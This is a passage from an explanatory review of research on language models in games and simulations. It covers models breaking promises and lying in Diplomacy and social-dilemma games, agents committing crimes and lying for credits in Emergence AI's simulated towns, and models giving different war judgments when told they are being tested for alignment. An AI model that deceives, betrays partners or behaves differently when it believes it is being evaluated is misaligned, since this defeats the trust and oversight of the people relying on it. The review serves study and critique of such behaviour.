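
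The program also made it harder to help an ally. Its list of possible orders included support for a player's own units, but models had to work out for themselves how to order support for anyone else's. Models were told in the prompt that they would not see the full negotiation when choosing orders, so they had to carry any promises forward in a summary. Some of the broken promises of support may therefore be mistakes.

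Attacking a player after promising not to is harder to do by accident, so the best evidence of a difference between models is that Kimi broke about half of its promises to protect or not attack other players, while Gemini broke about a fifth. These figures still depend on GPT-4o's judgement. It was instructed to count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible promises, and three runs on the same 50 messages agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

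Kimi clearly betrayed Italy in one game. Playing as France, it threatened war in 1906 unless Italy withdrew two armies, and offered talks about a demilitarised zone in return. Italy complied fully, but France invaded in spring 1908. In another game, Kimi played a struggling Turkey against o3's Russia. It gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, but Russia then moved against Ankara. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi bullies weak models and submits to strong ones. However, Kimi was also in a much stronger position in the first game, which alone could explain the contrast.

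#### How prompts changed passive play

Duffy and colleagues saw the models' frequent orders to hold position as a weakness and wrote three increasingly forceful prompts to reduce them. In the last prompt, they told players "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and called the players' units "conquistadors, not castle guards".

| Prompt | Mistral Small's orders to hold |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
| Lightly aggressive | 45.8% |
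| Encourages risk | 40.8% |
| Openly offensive | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France with the last prompt, up from three of ten with the original. If the prompts made no difference, an improvement at least that large would occur about 1 percent of the time.

The rules and payoffs stayed the same, so the models' passivity came at least partly from the original prompts. But the new prompts also explained tactics and gave examples of support orders, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than a more aggressive tone. More movement isn't always more aggression either, since a unit may move into an empty province. The published betrayal rates don't allow a comparison between prompts, so they don't show whether the aggressive wording also led models to break more promises.

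Even the original prompt told players to "expand aggressively", and its instructions for choosing orders set the goal of 18 supply centres and added "Nothing else will do." This ruled out the shared victory that lets human alliances survive, so a model that turned on its ally was partly doing what the prompt told it to do.

The researchers also tested whether lying works. They told a model playing Turkey, which every other player regarded as an enemy, to win the others over using a method they specified. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, and a fake administrator's command shifted opinions the most. This shows that Mistral Small, which played all the other powers, was easy to fool. Because the researchers told the models to lie, it doesn't show that models choose to.

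### Planned lies, changes of mind and forgotten promises

When a model breaks a promise, it may have told a *planned lie*, never intending to keep the promise. It may have had a *change of mind* after first intending to keep it. Or it may have *lost track* of the promise by forgetting it, misunderstanding it or failing to turn it into a valid move.

A planned lie is deceptive from the start. A change of mind can still be a betrayal, but the promise was honest when the player made it. Losing track is an error. More capable models should make fewer such errors, but they could also tell planned lies more effectively.

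The promise and the move look the same in all three cases, so researchers need more evidence to tell them apart.

| Test | Planned lie | Change of mind | Lost track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the model write a private plan before it promises | Plan contradicts the promise | Plan matches the promise | Plan matches the promise |
| Ask it to recall the promise just before it moves | Recalls it | Recalls it | Gets it wrong |
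| Remind it of the promise just before it moves | Little effect | Some effect possible | Prevents most breaches |
| Make it choose its move before it sends the message | Message still misstates the move | Impossible | Unlikely if the prompt repeats the move |

GPT-4o's judgements in the Diplomacy study can't separate these cases because they are based only on messages and orders. The models' private summaries could help, since each model was prompted to record which moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to make them. A summary that left out an agreement would suggest that the model had lost track of it, while one that recorded the agreement and a plan to ignore it would show that the model hadn't. But the models wrote these summaries after negotiating, so a model might have decided to break a promise only after making it.

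### Lying about a choice already made

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had each of 18 models choose A or B and then write a free-form message to another player, who had yet to choose. Because the model had already moved, a later change of mind could not explain a false message. The prompt did not suggest lying. In the main version, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a false message could help the model if the other player believed it.

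All 18 models misstated their choice in at least some conditions. Eleven did so significantly more often in the competitive game than in one where every outcome was worth zero. Eleven also did so more often when the other player had yet to choose than when that player had already chosen, so the message could change nothing. Many models therefore lied more when a lie could be useful, which is hard to explain if they were just losing track of their choice.

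The reminder "lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false messages in eight models. It eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still lied fairly often. Models that scored higher on separate reasoning tests tended to change how much they lied more in response to incentives. Most of the models are old, but this last result is a reason to repeat the experiment with current ones.

The highest rate of false messages in the competitive game was about 50 percent. Taylor and Bergen point out that an ideally rational player would lie half the time against another such player, because lying more often would give away its choice. But a model that wrote A or B at random would also reach 50 percent, so the rate alone isn't evidence of skill. A false message in this game isn't a betrayal, because the model never agrees to help or spare its opponent.

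### Promises that the researchers assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six standard games. Each game lasted one round and had three, four or five players.

| Game | Choice | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Players split the bill equally |
| Public Goods | Give 0 to 5 tokens to a shared pot | The group gains from each token, but the giver loses |
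| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5 dollars |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The lake collapses if players catch more than 3 each on average |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | The bar is fun only if fewer than half go |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | The lowest effort determines everyone's reward |

The models went against their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases, ranging from 29.4 percent for the small Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. They had not made these announcements themselves. To put every model in the same situations, the researchers told each one in the prompt what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual choice.

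Under this design, a model that ignores the announcement will almost always have a high rate of broken promises. In the Diner's Dilemma, a player who wants the highest payoff should always order the expensive dish. Half of the assigned announcements were "cheap", so this player would break 50 percent of them. In Public Goods, the same player would always give nothing and would break every announcement except zero, which is five out of six, or 83 percent. GPT-5 broke exactly 50 percent and 83 percent in these games. The prompt had told it to maximise its payoff, and its choices are what we would expect if it did that and ignored the announcement.

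Qwen3-30B, by contrast, kept to every announcement it made in Public Goods, although this usually cost it money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 42 to 49 percent of its announcements in that game, depending on group size. Models could therefore differ in how much weight they gave to an announcement, even under the same rules and instructions.

Some of the broken announcements helped everyone. Suppose three players share the lake, which collapses if they catch more than nine fish. You have announced 2 and the others 4 each, for a total of 10. If you catch 1 instead, the lake survives and nobody is worse off. The study counts this as a lie, but it is not a betrayal. Models were less likely to deviate when they could profit only by making the group worse off, as in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods. On average, they told such selfish lies at 38.4 percent of the opportunities, compared with 72.9 percent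 for profitable lies that did the group no harm.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. About half of the explanations didn't mention the announcement. The share was 83 percent for GPT-5 mini and 19 percent for the larger Qwen3-235B. The researchers conclude that models mostly broke promises because they pursued payoffs without reflection, rather than to deceive deliberately.

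That conclusion is reasonable for a promise the model never made, but the explanations are weak evidence about what it noticed. The prompt called only for "brief reasoning", so a model could have considered the announcement without mentioning it. A model is also unlikely to have forgotten the announcement, because it appeared in the same short prompt as the question.

### Promises that the models made themselves

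In the follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own announcements. Five players played ten rounds of each game. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, made a public announcement in turn and then chose an action. Afterwards they rated how much they trusted one another, and the next prompt included those ratings.

The final prompt repeated both the player's plan and its announcement, so players are unlikely to have broken their announcements because they lost track of them. The main remaining explanations are planned lies and changes of mind. The researchers counted a broken announcement as planned if the private plan had already contradicted it. The table shows results for groups in which all five players ran on the same model, with the planned share in brackets.

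| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |

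No model was consistently honest or dishonest, and their ranking by honesty changed from game to game. Llama broke the most announcements in five games and by far the fewest in the Tragedy of the Commons. This is evidence against a general disposition to break promises, or at least against one strong enough to show in every game.

The share of broken announcements that were planned also depended on the game. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, the most profitable choice is the same whatever the others do, so their announcements give a player no selfish reason to change its plan. Nearly all the broken announcements in these games were planned. In the other four games, the best choice depends on what the others do, and a player may learn something new from their announcements after making its own. For instance, if two players have said they will volunteer, a third may decide not to. In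 the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 planned only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements.

Changes of mind also led GPT-5.2 to keep its word. In 18.4 percent of its turns in the Volunteer's Dilemma, it announced one action while privately planning another, then did what it had announced. Comparing announcements only with plans would count these turns as lies, while comparing them only with actions would miss the contradiction.

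The prompts may have encouraged planned lies. Players were told to maximise their outcome and to state separately what they planned to do and what they would say in public, which invites a model to consider giving two different answers. A fair test would compare these prompts with ones that request only a plan. In So Long Sucker, a tool for private notes may also have encouraged the scheming it recorded.

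### Whether breaking a promise paid

The Diner's Dilemma shows how a broken promise can benefit one player and hurt the group. Five diners split the bill. The expensive dish costs 8 dollars and gives a diner 10 dollars' worth of enjoyment, while the cheap dish costs 2 and gives 5.

If all five order cheaply, the bill is 10 dollars. Each pays 2 and gains 5 − 2 = 3. If you promise to order cheaply and then choose the expensive dish, the bill rises to 16 and everyone pays 3.20. You gain 10 − 3.20 = 6.80, while each of the others gains 5 − 3.20 = 1.80.

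| What the five players order | Gain from the cheap dish | Gain from the expensive dish |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.00 | |
| One expensive, four cheap | 1.80 | 6.80 |
| Four expensive, one cheap | −1.80 | 3.20 |
| All expensive | | 2.00 |

Switching to the expensive dish always leaves you $3.80 better off, because you enjoy it $5 more and pay only a fifth of the extra $6. It costs each of the other four $1.20, or $4.80 altogether. If everyone reasons this way, all five order the expensive dish and each gain $2 instead of $3.

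GPT-5.2 players ended up in this position. They kept acting against their announcements, and each gained 2 dollars per round. By then, the players no longer believed each other's announcements, since their average trust in each other was 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Claude also earned an average of 2 dollars, although it broke far fewer announcements. Every Claude player broke its announcement in the first round and only 6 percent did in the second, but the players' earnings hardly changed. They had evidently kept ordering the expensive dish and started to announce it truthfully, so they broke fewer announcements without cooperating more.

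Llama's rate of 98.4 percent is even more misleading, because it includes hardly any betrayal. Its players usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so their broken announcements helped the group. They earned 2.99 dollars each, almost the maximum that all five could earn together.

Public Goods shows the same ambiguity. GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and very few by the last, but only Claude became noticeably more cooperative as well as more honest. Final earnings imply that GPT-5.2's players were giving almost nothing and admitting it, while Claude's were giving about two of their five tokens.

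Breaking promises could also hurt everyone. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 98 percent of Llama players did not do what they had announced. Nobody volunteered in any group, so every player lost 5 dollars.

#### Groups with different models

Shi and colleagues also had different models play the Diner's Dilemma together, and Llama earned far less than GPT-5.2 and Claude. A single Llama player that announced first earned $0.82 per round, while the four GPT-5.2 players with it earned $2.37 each. With four Claude players, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62 each. The researchers argue that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as non-binding, so Llama kept cooperating with players that had lied to it.

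The payoffs support only part of this account. They are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one about 31 percent of the time against GPT-5.2 and 52 percent against Claude. But Llama cooperated more, and lost more, against Claude even though Claude was deceptive in only 14 percent of its turns in these games, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.2. Llama also matched the majority's announcements only 52 to 55 percent of the time, barely above chance.

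Llama's losses against Claude therefore seem to come mostly from ordering the cheap dish when the others had openly said they wouldn't. Llama is thus easy to exploit, but not necessarily easy to deceive. To test the researchers' explanation, someone could remove the majority's announcements and see whether Llama still orders the cheap dish as often.

### Why people keep promises

People often keep promises even when nothing enforces them. The economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) had one player decide whether to trust another, who could then cooperate or keep more money. When the second player could send a message first, cooperation became more common, and most of those who promised to cooperate did so. The experiment partly hid their choices, so a disappointed partner could not be sure the other player had cheated. Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that people feel guilty about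 letting down someone who expects them to cooperate.

Christoph Vanberg (2008) tested whether people keep promises because their partners expect them to. After players exchanged messages, he gave some of them a new partner, who had received a promise from someone else. Players were more likely to keep their own promises than to honour someone else's, even though the new partners expected about the same treatment. People therefore seem to care about keeping their word, not only about disappointing others.

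Vanberg's result is a reason not to compare human promise-keeping with the 56.6 percent in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. A model told that it "publicly announced" something is in some ways closer to a player who has inherited someone else's promise. The models in *When Agents Lie* wrote their own announcements, so that study allows a better comparison with people. But its games had five players and ten rounds, and its prompts told players to maximise their payoff, so its rates still can't show that models are less inclined than people to keep promises.

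A version of Vanberg's experiment with models would give a more direct comparison. Some models would write a promise, while others would be given the same words as another player's promise. The final prompt would repeat the promise in both cases, so forgetting it could not explain the results. If models kept both kinds of promise equally often, having made the promise themselves would not affect their behavior as it does people's.

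## Simulated towns run for fifteen days

Most of the games so far involve one kind of conflict and end within a few dozen moves. In spring 2026, the New York company Emergence AI left language models running for fifteen days in simulated towns, where they could pass laws and write blogs as well as rob, punch and set fires. *Emergence World*, the company's May blog post announcing the results, reported no crimes in one model's town and 683 in another's.

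### How the towns worked

Each town had ten agents, characters that a language model controlled by choosing one tool at a time. The agents' names and roles, such as scientist, explorer or conflict mediator, were the same in every town. They could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. An agent could hug a neighbour, research a question at the library or publish a blog post. It could also punch or threaten someone, steal credits or set fire to a building.

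Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. To recharge, it had to go home and spend credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more every few days by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agent deserved a grant. It could also ask a neighbour for credits, or steal up to ten at once.

Any agent could propose a law, a new tool or the removal of another agent, and a proposal passed with 70 percent support. The initial rules banned theft, violence and arson. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mix of all four.

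| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | When the town died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | After about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | Within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 | |

In *Emergence World*, the company's paper on the experiment, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) define a crime as a successful punch, theft or act of arson, although Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* objected that the experiment did not seem to define one. Threats and failed attempts don't count, and a punch counts as much as burning down a library. All three crimes count as aggression.

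The crime totals also depend on how long the agents lived. Gemini's town had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day over fifteen days. Grok's town lasted four days and had a similar or higher rate.

### Peaceful towns could still die out

The four single-model towns cover every combination of crime and survival. Claude's town was peaceful and survived, Gemini's was violent and survived, Grok's was violent and died out, and GPT-5-mini's was peaceful and died out. Aggression alone therefore did not determine whether a town survived.

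According to Emergence AI, the GPT-5-mini agents died because they failed to do what survival required. They also did little else, casting no votes on proposals, and at least three agents visited the same building in less than a quarter of cases. Their inactivity gave them fewer chances to commit crimes, but it doesn't fully explain their low total, since crimes made up only 0.4 percent of their actions, compared with 5.3 percent in Gemini's town.

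Agents died only when they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them, so a punch could not kill anyone. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless attributes the deaths in Grok's town to its crimes. It also credits Gemini with maintaining order, although Gemini's town had the most crimes.

Crime could still have contributed, because theft takes credits that an agent needs for energy and a fire closes a building for four hours. But one Grok agent, Mira, never recharged, even though it held about 15 credits while telling everyone that it was dying and needed one more. Agents in GPT-5-mini's town failed in a similar way, as did the robots in *Survival Games* that starved with food left over. Checking how many other Grok agents died with unspent credits would show how much of the collapse came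 from neglect rather than crime.

#### Lies in the town without crime

Claude's agents committed no crimes, but they told more confirmed lies than agents in any other town. Typically, an agent asked the others for a credit and claimed to have none, while the town's records showed that it had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such lies in Claude's town and four in Grok's.

The gap is smaller than it looks because Claude's town lasted nearly four times as long, and both towns had roughly one confirmed lie a day. A plea sent to five neighbours also counts as five lies. The 29 messages flagged in Claude's town came from about six episodes, and 11 of them were part of openly declared experiments with false claims.

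Gizmodo also criticised Claude's town for approving almost everything, since 98 percent of its votes were in favour. The voting rule probably exaggerates this agreement, because a proposal passed as soon as six agents had joined its proposer, and the remaining three might never vote. The town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of just under six per proposal.

### What the prompt encouraged

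The prompt banned violence but also suggested it. Each agent had a need called Influence, which it could restore by writing good blog posts, getting proposals accepted or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions". The first examples of these interactions were punching and intimidation. The next sentence was a warning that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description listed arson as an extreme crime, to be used only if the character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which gives a model a motive for its character to commit arson.

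Some of the roles also encouraged misconduct. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", using methods that included physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist was told to "take what you can". Akkil and colleagues explain that they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas, so the number of crimes partly reflects how they wrote those dilemmas. The blog alphai.cz (2026) likewise cautions that much depends on how developers build such a world.

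However, the shared text can't explain why the towns differed, because Claude's agents read the same invitations and committed no crimes. Claude's, Gemini's and Grok's agents could all restore Influence with a hug or a blog post, but Gemini's and Grok's often punched someone instead.

The prompts also differed slightly, because each named the model that powered the agent. A model trained on text about Grok's provocative reputation might act more provocatively when told that it is Grok. Researchers could easily test this by removing that line or giving a model the wrong name.

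### Whether the mixed town corrupted its agents

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from the agents around it. If so, this matters because companies usually test models alone but may use them alongside other companies' models.

The table shows how many offences each model's agents committed in the mixed town and how many they would have committed if each had matched the average agent in its own model's town.

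| Model | Agents in mixed town | Offences expected | Offences committed | Share of actions, own town | Share of actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 205 | 219 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 55 | 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 0.04% |

The total of 237 is close to the 260 expected from adding the models together. Gemini's agents remained violent, and GPT-5-mini's rate barely changed. Grok's agents changed the most, becoming far more peaceful.

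#### Claude's three offences

Of the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, only Kade committed any offences, three in all. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora, listing the fires, and then stole from it twice.

Retaliation explains this better than imitation. Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home, and its threat was about the fires. If Claude's agents had been copying their neighbours, two of them should have committed more than three offences in 8,168 actions, since they lived alongside agents that committed more than 200. Scarcity may have contributed to the thefts, because agents recharge at home, but nothing in Kade's message suggested that it needed credits.

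The change in Kade's behaviour is also small enough to be partly luck. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in Claude's. If three offences were spread at random across those actions, all three would fall in the mixed town about a third of the time. The other nine agents in Claude's town also committed no offences, so the contrast between the towns is probably real, but the evidence for it comes from a single quarrel.

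#### Why Grok's agents calmed down

Akkil and colleagues suggest that peaceful neighbours restrained Grok's agents. Less retaliation could also explain the restraint, without any change in norms. In Grok's own town, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day and Anchor immediately hit back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole from it, and Anchor threatened it back. By the end of the day, five agents had broken the rules. In the mixed town, Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini, so Grok's agents had fewer neighbours likely to retaliate.

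The roles differed too. Grok played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed town, while its average in its own town also includes the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, two of the first to fight. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, committed nine of Grok's ten offences in the mixed town. A fairer test would compare the same three characters in both towns. It should also confirm that both towns used the same version of the model, because the published settings list a non-reasoning version for Grok's town and only "grok-4-1-fast" for the mixed one, though that may just be an abbreviation.

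#### Scarcity, role and the end of the crime wave

Scarcity does not explain most of the mixed town's crime. Only 24 of the 237 offences were theft, the only crime that brings in credits. Another 55 were arson, and 158 were violent offences, which can restore Influence but not energy.

Akkil and colleagues argue that the offences depend on the model rather than the role, because Kade offended in 0.07 percent of its actions when it ran on Claude and 3.6 percent in Grok's town. But agents running on the same model differed widely. Among Gemini's agents in the mixed town, Flora offended in 7.8 percent of actions, Mira in 3.1 percent and Anchor in 0.6 percent, even though Anchor's role called most openly for confrontation. Some of this variation must come from the roles or from what happened to each agent.

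Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Emergence AI notes in passing that seven of the ten agents had died, which is a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have developed some restraint. The number of crimes per surviving agent would show whether those agents had become more peaceful.

The two accounts also disagree on the numbers. The blog post reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither explains the difference. One passage in the paper puts the number of fires Flora set at 28, and another puts it at 56. The breakdown also counts Kade's threat, which is not a crime under the paper's definition. These discrepancies don't change which agents were most violent, but measuring small differences such as Claude's requires more careful counting.

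### How much one run can show about a model

The figures for each town come from one run, which Akkil and colleagues chose as representative. They ran each town several times and report that the general pattern stayed the same, but they don't give the number of runs or the range of results, or explain how they chose the representative run. If "several" means three, a town with a 50% chance of turning out peaceful would have a one-in-eight chance of being peaceful in all three runs.

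Having ten agents in a town doesn't solve this problem, because their actions are not independent. One punch can start a chain of retaliation, so a single early quarrel might account for dozens of crimes. The 683 crimes in Gemini's town are therefore closer to one observation of Gemini's behavior than to 683 separate ones.

The agents received real New York weather and news and could search the internet, which adds some uncertainty to the results. Every town got the same weather and news on the same schedule, so a news story is unlikely to explain why one was peaceful and another violent. But anyone repeating the experiment later would get different news unless they turned off the live data, which the platform allows.

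The models also came from different levels of their companies' ranges. The researchers chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions to save money and describe the set as matched by cost, but they used Anthropic's Sonnet rather than its smaller model, Haiku. Grok ran without hidden reasoning. GPT-5-mini's failure to recharge may reflect planning limits that a larger OpenAI model might not have. Capability alone can't explain the crime figures, though, since Gemini's agents managed their energy well enough to survive and still committed the most crimes.

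The researchers interpret the crimes in two ways. When they define their measure, they write that a high count under identical rules points to the model rather than the environment. In their list of limitations, they describe the results as illustrations, not causal claims about the models. The second interpretation is too cautious if the unpublished runs do agree. But the researchers didn't vary the wording or the rules, so the results still don't establish a disposition.

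The press largely ignored the caution. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, a Fortune article (Angelo, 2026), called Claude the safest in its headline and contrasted it with Grok's crimes and extinction.

#### Whether the long run caused the crimes

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers attribute the crimes to the length of the experiment, which gave agents time to develop distinct personalities. Grok's town is a clear counterexample, because its agents were fighting within hours.

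Gemini's town offers more support. An automatic classifier flagged about 37 actions a day there as violations in the first eight days and about 80 a day in the last nine. But it also flagged failed attempts and mentions of earlier crimes, and agents had more past crimes to mention over time. The running total of successful crimes rose at a nearly steady rate, which suggests that Gemini's agents were violent from early on and mostly stayed that way.

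#### The search for a replication

Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment. In the newsletter article *Emergence World*, aigovernancelead praises the public replays and code but lists the small number of agents, random variation and engineered incentives among the limitations.

Emergence AI has run a second season. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026) that it kept the same characters and roles, added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and introduced unexpected shocks. *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, a Chinese news report by 杨 on the results, describes seven towns that ran for 16 days. In one scenario, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The report gives no crime figures for each model, so it can't confirm the original ranking. Even with those figures, the new shocks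 would make a direct comparison difficult.

An independent replication could use one-week runs instead of fifteen-day ones, because the researchers found that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week. The same amount of computing would allow at least twice as many runs. A few dozen short runs per model, without live news, would show how often Claude's town stays peaceful and how often Grok's turns violent. The mixed town would need extra runs in which the models swap characters, to separate the effect of a model's neighbours from the effect of its role.

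## Changing the wording while the rules stay fixed

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin measured the effect of adding a single sentence to a prompt about war. This experiment was separate from his attack-or-refrain game, which, like Emergence AI's towns, did not test a change of wording alone.

### One sentence about a test

Each prompt cast the model as a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. It listed five forecasts, each either low or high, giving 32 possible scenarios. The model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100, without giving reasons. Twenty recent models rated every scenario ten times with the ordinary prompt and ten times with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, giving 12,800 judgments.

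| | Ordinary prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to start the war | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| Models for which probability of success mattered most | 17 | 8 |
| Models for which civilian victims mattered most | 3 | 12 |
| Effect of a high probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Effect of many civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Effect of high domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Effect of many military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
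| Effect of a high economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The last five rows show how far each forecast moved the score, up or down, measured in standard deviations of a model's own scores. This makes priorities comparable even though the added sentence narrowed the range of scores.

Mean willingness fell for all 20 models. The drops ranged from 5.4 points for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which fell to almost zero.

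### A lower score and a different decision rule

A model can become less willing to start any war without changing its view of which wars are worth starting. Here are invented scores for two wars, one likely to succeed but kill many civilians and the other likely to fail but kill few.

| | Likely success, many civilian victims | Unlikely success, few civilian victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 30 | 15 |
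| Added sentence changes only the level | 10 | 5 |
| Added sentence also changes the rule | 5 | 10 |

The mean is 7.5 in both lower rows, so an evaluator who recorded only the mean would miss the difference between them. In the middle row the model is more cautious but still prefers the war it can win, while in the bottom row it has reversed that preference.

The same comparison explains the counts in Chupilkin's results. Since every combination of forecasts appeared equally often, success mattered more than civilian victims exactly when a model gave the first kind of war a higher average score than the second. When the sentence was present, nine models switched from giving more weight to success to giving more weight to civilian victims, and none switched the other way. Extra caution alone would lower both scores but would not normally swap their order.

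The second change is more serious for anyone using such a test to predict behaviour. If only the level changed, the test would understate how willing a model is to fight but still show what makes it more likely to fight. If the rule changes too, an evaluator who always tells the model it is being tested could conclude that civilian deaths influence its decisions most, even if winning influences them more when it isn't told.

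The relative effect of civilian victims hardly changed, and the small increase could be chance, so the switch doesn't mean that the models became more concerned about civilians. Success, domestic support, military victims and economic cost all lost influence. Chupilkin describes this as selective suppression of the considerations that justify war, which fits the pooled results well. This description is less informative about Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose 320 scores with the added sentence total only about 19 points, so its priorities in that condition depend on a few answers.

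### What the added sentence leaves open

Chupilkin tested only one sentence, which mentions both a test and human values. Either mention could have lowered the scores. In Taylor and Bergen's experiment, the reminder that lying is morally wrong did not mention a test, yet it reduced false messages in eight models. A reminder of human values might reduce support for war in the same way. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing "You are tested for strategic skill" with "Consider human values" and including a neutral sentence of similar length.

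The results don't establish deception either, as Chupilkin points out. The sentence stated what the evaluator was looking for, and a model that took it as an instruction would also have lowered its scores. Establishing deception would require evidence that the model was hiding a different judgment, which a score alone can't provide.

This also wasn't a game, since the model had no opponent and its answer had no consequences. A drop from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of willingness can't be converted into a drop in attacks, because nobody knows at what score a model would attack if it had to choose. If the threshold were 50, many of the drops in score wouldn't change a decision. Adding the same sentence to the attack-or-refrain game would show whether GPT-5 still goes to war in 95 percent of games.

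### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

People also respond to wording. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some played it as the "Wall Street Game" and others as the "Community Game", with the same payoffs. People who knew the players had predicted how they would behave, but their predictions did not separate cooperators from defectors, and the game's name had a much larger effect than the predictors expected.

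*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists the original result as 34.6 percentage points more cooperation in the Community Game, among 48 people. Later experiments with similar labels mostly found smaller differences. Ellingsen and colleagues found 18.5 points among 448 people, and Columbus and colleagues found 10.7 points among 204. In a small experiment by De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, cooperation was 8.9 points lower under the community label than under a banking one. The original figure is therefore probably too high to represent the typical effect in humans.

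A game's label can change how people play by changing what they expect their partner to do, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and you dislike cheating a cooperative partner so much that the 5 points feel like 2. If you think your partner will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* to you and defecting is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above one-half. If "Wall Street" leads you to expect cooperation 40 percent of the time and "Community" leads you to expect it 60 percent of the time, you will defect in the Wall Street game and cooperate in the Community game.

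Some evidence suggests that labels work by changing what players expect their partners to do. *Investigating Dishonesty* reports that their effect disappears when players move one after the other. A player who has already seen the partner's choice doesn't need to guess it from the name of the game.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs* also reports a new experiment in which 188 people in Zurich played games of contributing to a shared pot under one of four titles. They first divided money between themselves and a stranger in 15 different ways, as a separate measure of how much they cared about others. Over ten rounds, people contributed more under the Community title than under the Wall Street title, but the title made no clear difference to single-round contributions. Concern for others predicted contributions in the repeated game, most strongly under the Community title. Under the Wall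 Street title, people seemed to set that concern aside. The wording of a game may therefore hide a real disposition almost completely, which could help explain why acquaintances predicted so badly in the 2004 study.

### How far wording moves models

GPT-4o attacked less when the energy-grid prompt called it a player in a game, but this result came from only a few trials. The forceful prompts that made Diplomacy players less passive also contained tactical advice, so they changed more than the wording. Other researchers have made more controlled comparisons.

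The largest effect comes from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which asked 82 models to vote in an imaginary life-or-death ballot. If most people choose B, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who chose A survive. One version of the prompt addressed the model directly, telling it "If you choose option A, you will survive" and warning that choosing B could mean death. The other described what would happen to the whole group if most people chose A and if most chose B.

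| Model family | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, group wording |
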